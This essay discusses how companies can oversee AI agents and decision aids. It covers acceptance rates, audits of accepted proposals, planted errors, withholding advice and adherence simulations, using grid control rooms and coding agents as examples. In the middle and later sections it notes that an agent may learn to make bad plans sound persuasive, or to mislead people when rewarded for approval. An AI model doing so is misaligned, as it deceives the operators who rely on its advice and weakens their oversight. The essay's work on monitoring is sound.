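All these figures come from the company that sells the agent, and independent evidence is harder to find. Anthropic cites Sarkar (2025), who found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. They may be better at recognising good code, or they may check less.

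A programmer can have a sensible reason to stop reading requests. Suppose reading one properly takes 30 seconds, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a careful reader catches 60 per cent of the harmful ones. Reading 1,000 requests then takes more than eight hours and prevents 0.6 mistakes on average, so it saves time only if a mistake takes more than about 14 hours to fix. A programmer who can undo most mistakes in an hour has little to gain from reading, although the company may lose a great deal if a mistake reaches its customers.

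Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its study didn't measure whether users caught more of the agent's mistakes by approving each action or by watching the agent work. Anthropic also acknowledges that software is easier to test than a medical decision. But the calculation above supports its argument where mistakes are easy to undo.

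As a compromise, an agent could ask for approval only before irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions of its customers' agents appeared irreversible. At that rate, a user would get eight requests instead of 1,000 and could read them all in four minutes. But the software would have to recognise irreversible actions reliably, and a series of reversible steps can still add up to serious harm.

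### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

A dispatcher may accept nearly every proposal because the agent is excellent or because nobody has time to check. The agent may also have learnt to propose whatever the dispatcher was already going to do, or to make bad plans sound good. A low override rate under supervised autonomy is just as ambiguous, because there may have been nothing to correct or the dispatcher may have been busy with another alarm.

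Suppose two control rooms each receive 1,000 proposals and accept 960 of them.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals that the dispatchers reject | 36 | 36 |
| Right proposals that they reject | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong proposals that they accept | 4 | 164 |
| Right proposals that they accept | 956 | 796 |

Dispatchers in both rooms accept 96 per cent of the agent's recommendations and override the rest. In each room, nine in ten overrides are justified. But dispatchers in Room A catch 90 per cent of the agent's errors, while those in Room B catch 18 per cent. A manager couldn't tell the rooms apart by looking at the acceptance rates, or even by carefully studying every override.

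Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, which could have meant that supervision became less careful. Anthropic's more favourable reading is plausible because the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, although Claude judged which tasks succeeded.

### Finding the errors that people accept

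To tell Room A from Room B, a company first needs a log that separately records and timestamps the recommendation, the action taken and the outcome. Otherwise the agent can get credit or blame for advice that nobody followed. The car-parts retailer could work out what its buyers' overrides cost because it knew what the software had recommended, what each shop had stocked and the resulting profit. California's employers will need similar records to prove how they decided to dismiss someone.

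The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides, and to use patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring, training and the system itself. This is useful, but it would miss the 164 errors in Room B, so someone also has to audit a random sample of accepted proposals.

In a sample of 100 accepted proposals, an auditor would expect to find about 17 wrong ones in Room B and probably none in Room A. If the auditor finds no errors in 100 cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.5 per cent would take about 600 cases without an error. A random sample may miss rare but disastrous errors, so it makes more sense to audit every proposal that could have caused a blackout. Auditors are also prone to automation bias, so they should form a view before seeing the agent's recommendation.

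An audit depends on somebody being able to find out later which proposals were wrong. Where that takes too long, a company can insert errors of its own and count how many the operators catch. With 50 inserted errors, the dispatchers in Room A would catch about 45 and those in Room B about nine. The company can then estimate how many real errors the agent made:

real errors = real errors caught / share of inserted errors caught

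For Room A this gives 36 / 0.9 = 40, and for Room B 36 / 0.18 = 200. Both estimates are correct, but only because the inserted errors in this example are exactly as hard to spot as the real ones. If the inserted errors were easier to spot, the company would overestimate the share of real errors its dispatchers catch and underestimate the number they miss.

If the dispatcher accepts an inserted error, the software must intercept it before it affects the grid. Dispatchers should know that such tests take place, and the tests should stop during an emergency. The designer also has to keep the results out of the agent's training data, or the agent will learn from proposals it never made.

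Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment included deliberately wrong suggestions, which swayed even very experienced radiologists. This supports using planted errors to measure vigilance, but it doesn't show that regular tests improve vigilance. Regular tests might help, since people who expect errors may look harder for them, but they might also make operators suspicious of good advice.

### Finding out whether the advice helps

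A company also needs to know whether the advice still helps and whether dispatchers can still work without it. Withholding advice in a small random share of cases, as in the encouragement design described earlier, would show both, but the case for doing this permanently as part of oversight is supported more by reasoning than by trials. Unassisted work was informative in the Polish colonoscopy study, where researchers could detect a fall in the doctors' performance only because the doctors still did some examinations without AI.

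The share of cases in which advice is withheld can't be too small, though. A control room that considers ten proposals a day has 3,650 a year. If it withholds advice in 5 per cent of them and dispatchers succeed in about 80 per cent of those cases, the margin of error on their success rate is about 6 percentage points after a year. That is enough to detect a large drop in skill but not a modest one. Combining data from ten similar control rooms would reduce the margin to about 2 points.

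### Tests before launch and after each change

Testing can reveal some failures before any operator sees the advice. Developers usually test advice as if everyone will follow it, which can hide the harm that partial adherence causes. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet therefore encourage developers to also test systematically how well a system works at different levels of adherence.

For a grid tool, the developer would run the simulator with adherence levels from 0 to 1 and compare each result with what dispatchers achieve alone. Suppose the advice helps when adherence is above 0.7 and does harm below that. If a trial in the control room suggests a level between 0.65 and 0.8, the developer should change the advice before launch. Repeating the simulation with less skilled dispatchers, and with refusals concentrated in the hardest cases, would also be useful, because an average adherence level doesn't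 show how skilled the dispatchers are or which advice they refuse. The evidence for this test comes from simulations, and its practical value depends on how closely the simulated dispatchers resemble real ones.

Once the system is in use, the agent's reward should not include the acceptance rate, or the agent may learn to persuade people. The best evidence for this risk comes from Wen and colleagues, whose model misled people far less often when they rewarded correctness instead of approval. The designer can still use acceptances to estimate adherence or to find out which screens confuse people. Managers should be equally careful about setting targets for acceptance, because a dispatcher whose bonus depends on few overrides will avoid overriding the system.

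A system that moves from suggesting to acting needs a new evaluation, because its record as an adviser includes the work of the people who checked it. The better those people were at catching errors, the more the record understates the agent's own error rate. In Room A, only four wrong actions in 1,000 reached the grid. If the company took that as the agent's own error rate and removed the dispatchers, the number would rise to 40. In Room B, it would rise from 164 to 200.

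The agent may also meet situations that dispatchers used to steer it away from, and it may act faster than anyone can intervene. A developer who turns an adviser into a controller should therefore expect to test it in that new role. The system might also lose the AI Act's exemption for older systems if regulators consider this a significant change of design.

The air traffic control exam that Carvell and colleagues adapted is a good model for effective oversight because the agent has to do the job alone. The exam covers objectives that the training college can trace to UK regulations. The assessor examines every grade below the top of a four-point scale. A small, isolated error rarely leads to failure, but a pattern of errors can. Like trainees, the agent has to be satisfactory in every skill, which is a higher standard than an average score because excellent planning can't make up for poor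 safety.

Such an exam is too slow for a coding agent like Composer, which can get a new version every five hours. Its developer could run quick automatic tests on every version and save the full evaluation for changes to what the agent may do without human approval.

### The objection that oversight costs too much

These measures take time from people who are often short of it, and some make individual decisions worse. For example, a dispatcher may miss a good plan because no advice was given, or notice a real problem too late while busy rejecting a planted error. In a hospital, similar mistakes can harm patients.

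Checking takes a manageable amount of time if the number of proposals is manageable. If, for every 1,000 proposals, an auditor spends 15 minutes on each of 100 cases and dispatchers spend two minutes on each of 50 inserted errors, the total is less than 27 hours, or about 16 minutes a day at ten proposals a day. An agent that takes 1,000 actions in an afternoon would need a much smaller sample and more automatic checking, but its users could also save hours by dropping routine approvals that don't protect anyone.

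Most of the measures don't make decisions worse. Separate records, audits of past cases and simulations don't change any decisions, and they are enough to tell Room A from Room B, so a company should start with them. Inserted errors take up some attention, and withholding advice is the only measure that deliberately gives someone less help.

If advice raises the success rate by 4 percentage points, withholding it in 5 per cent of 3,650 cases a year causes about seven extra failures. That may be acceptable if a failure means balancing the grid in a slightly more expensive way, especially since the advice could turn out to be useless or harmful.

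Randomly withholding treatment advice isn't acceptable if a failure means a death and there is already good evidence that the advice prevents it. It is easiest to defend while doctors are unsure whether the advice helps, with an independent committee that can stop the experiment once the answer is clear. After that, a hospital can ask doctors to record their own plan before they see the recommendation, so that every patient still benefits from the advice. But doctors who know a recommendation is coming may put less effort into their own plan, which would give the hospital a less reliable picture of what they could do without it.
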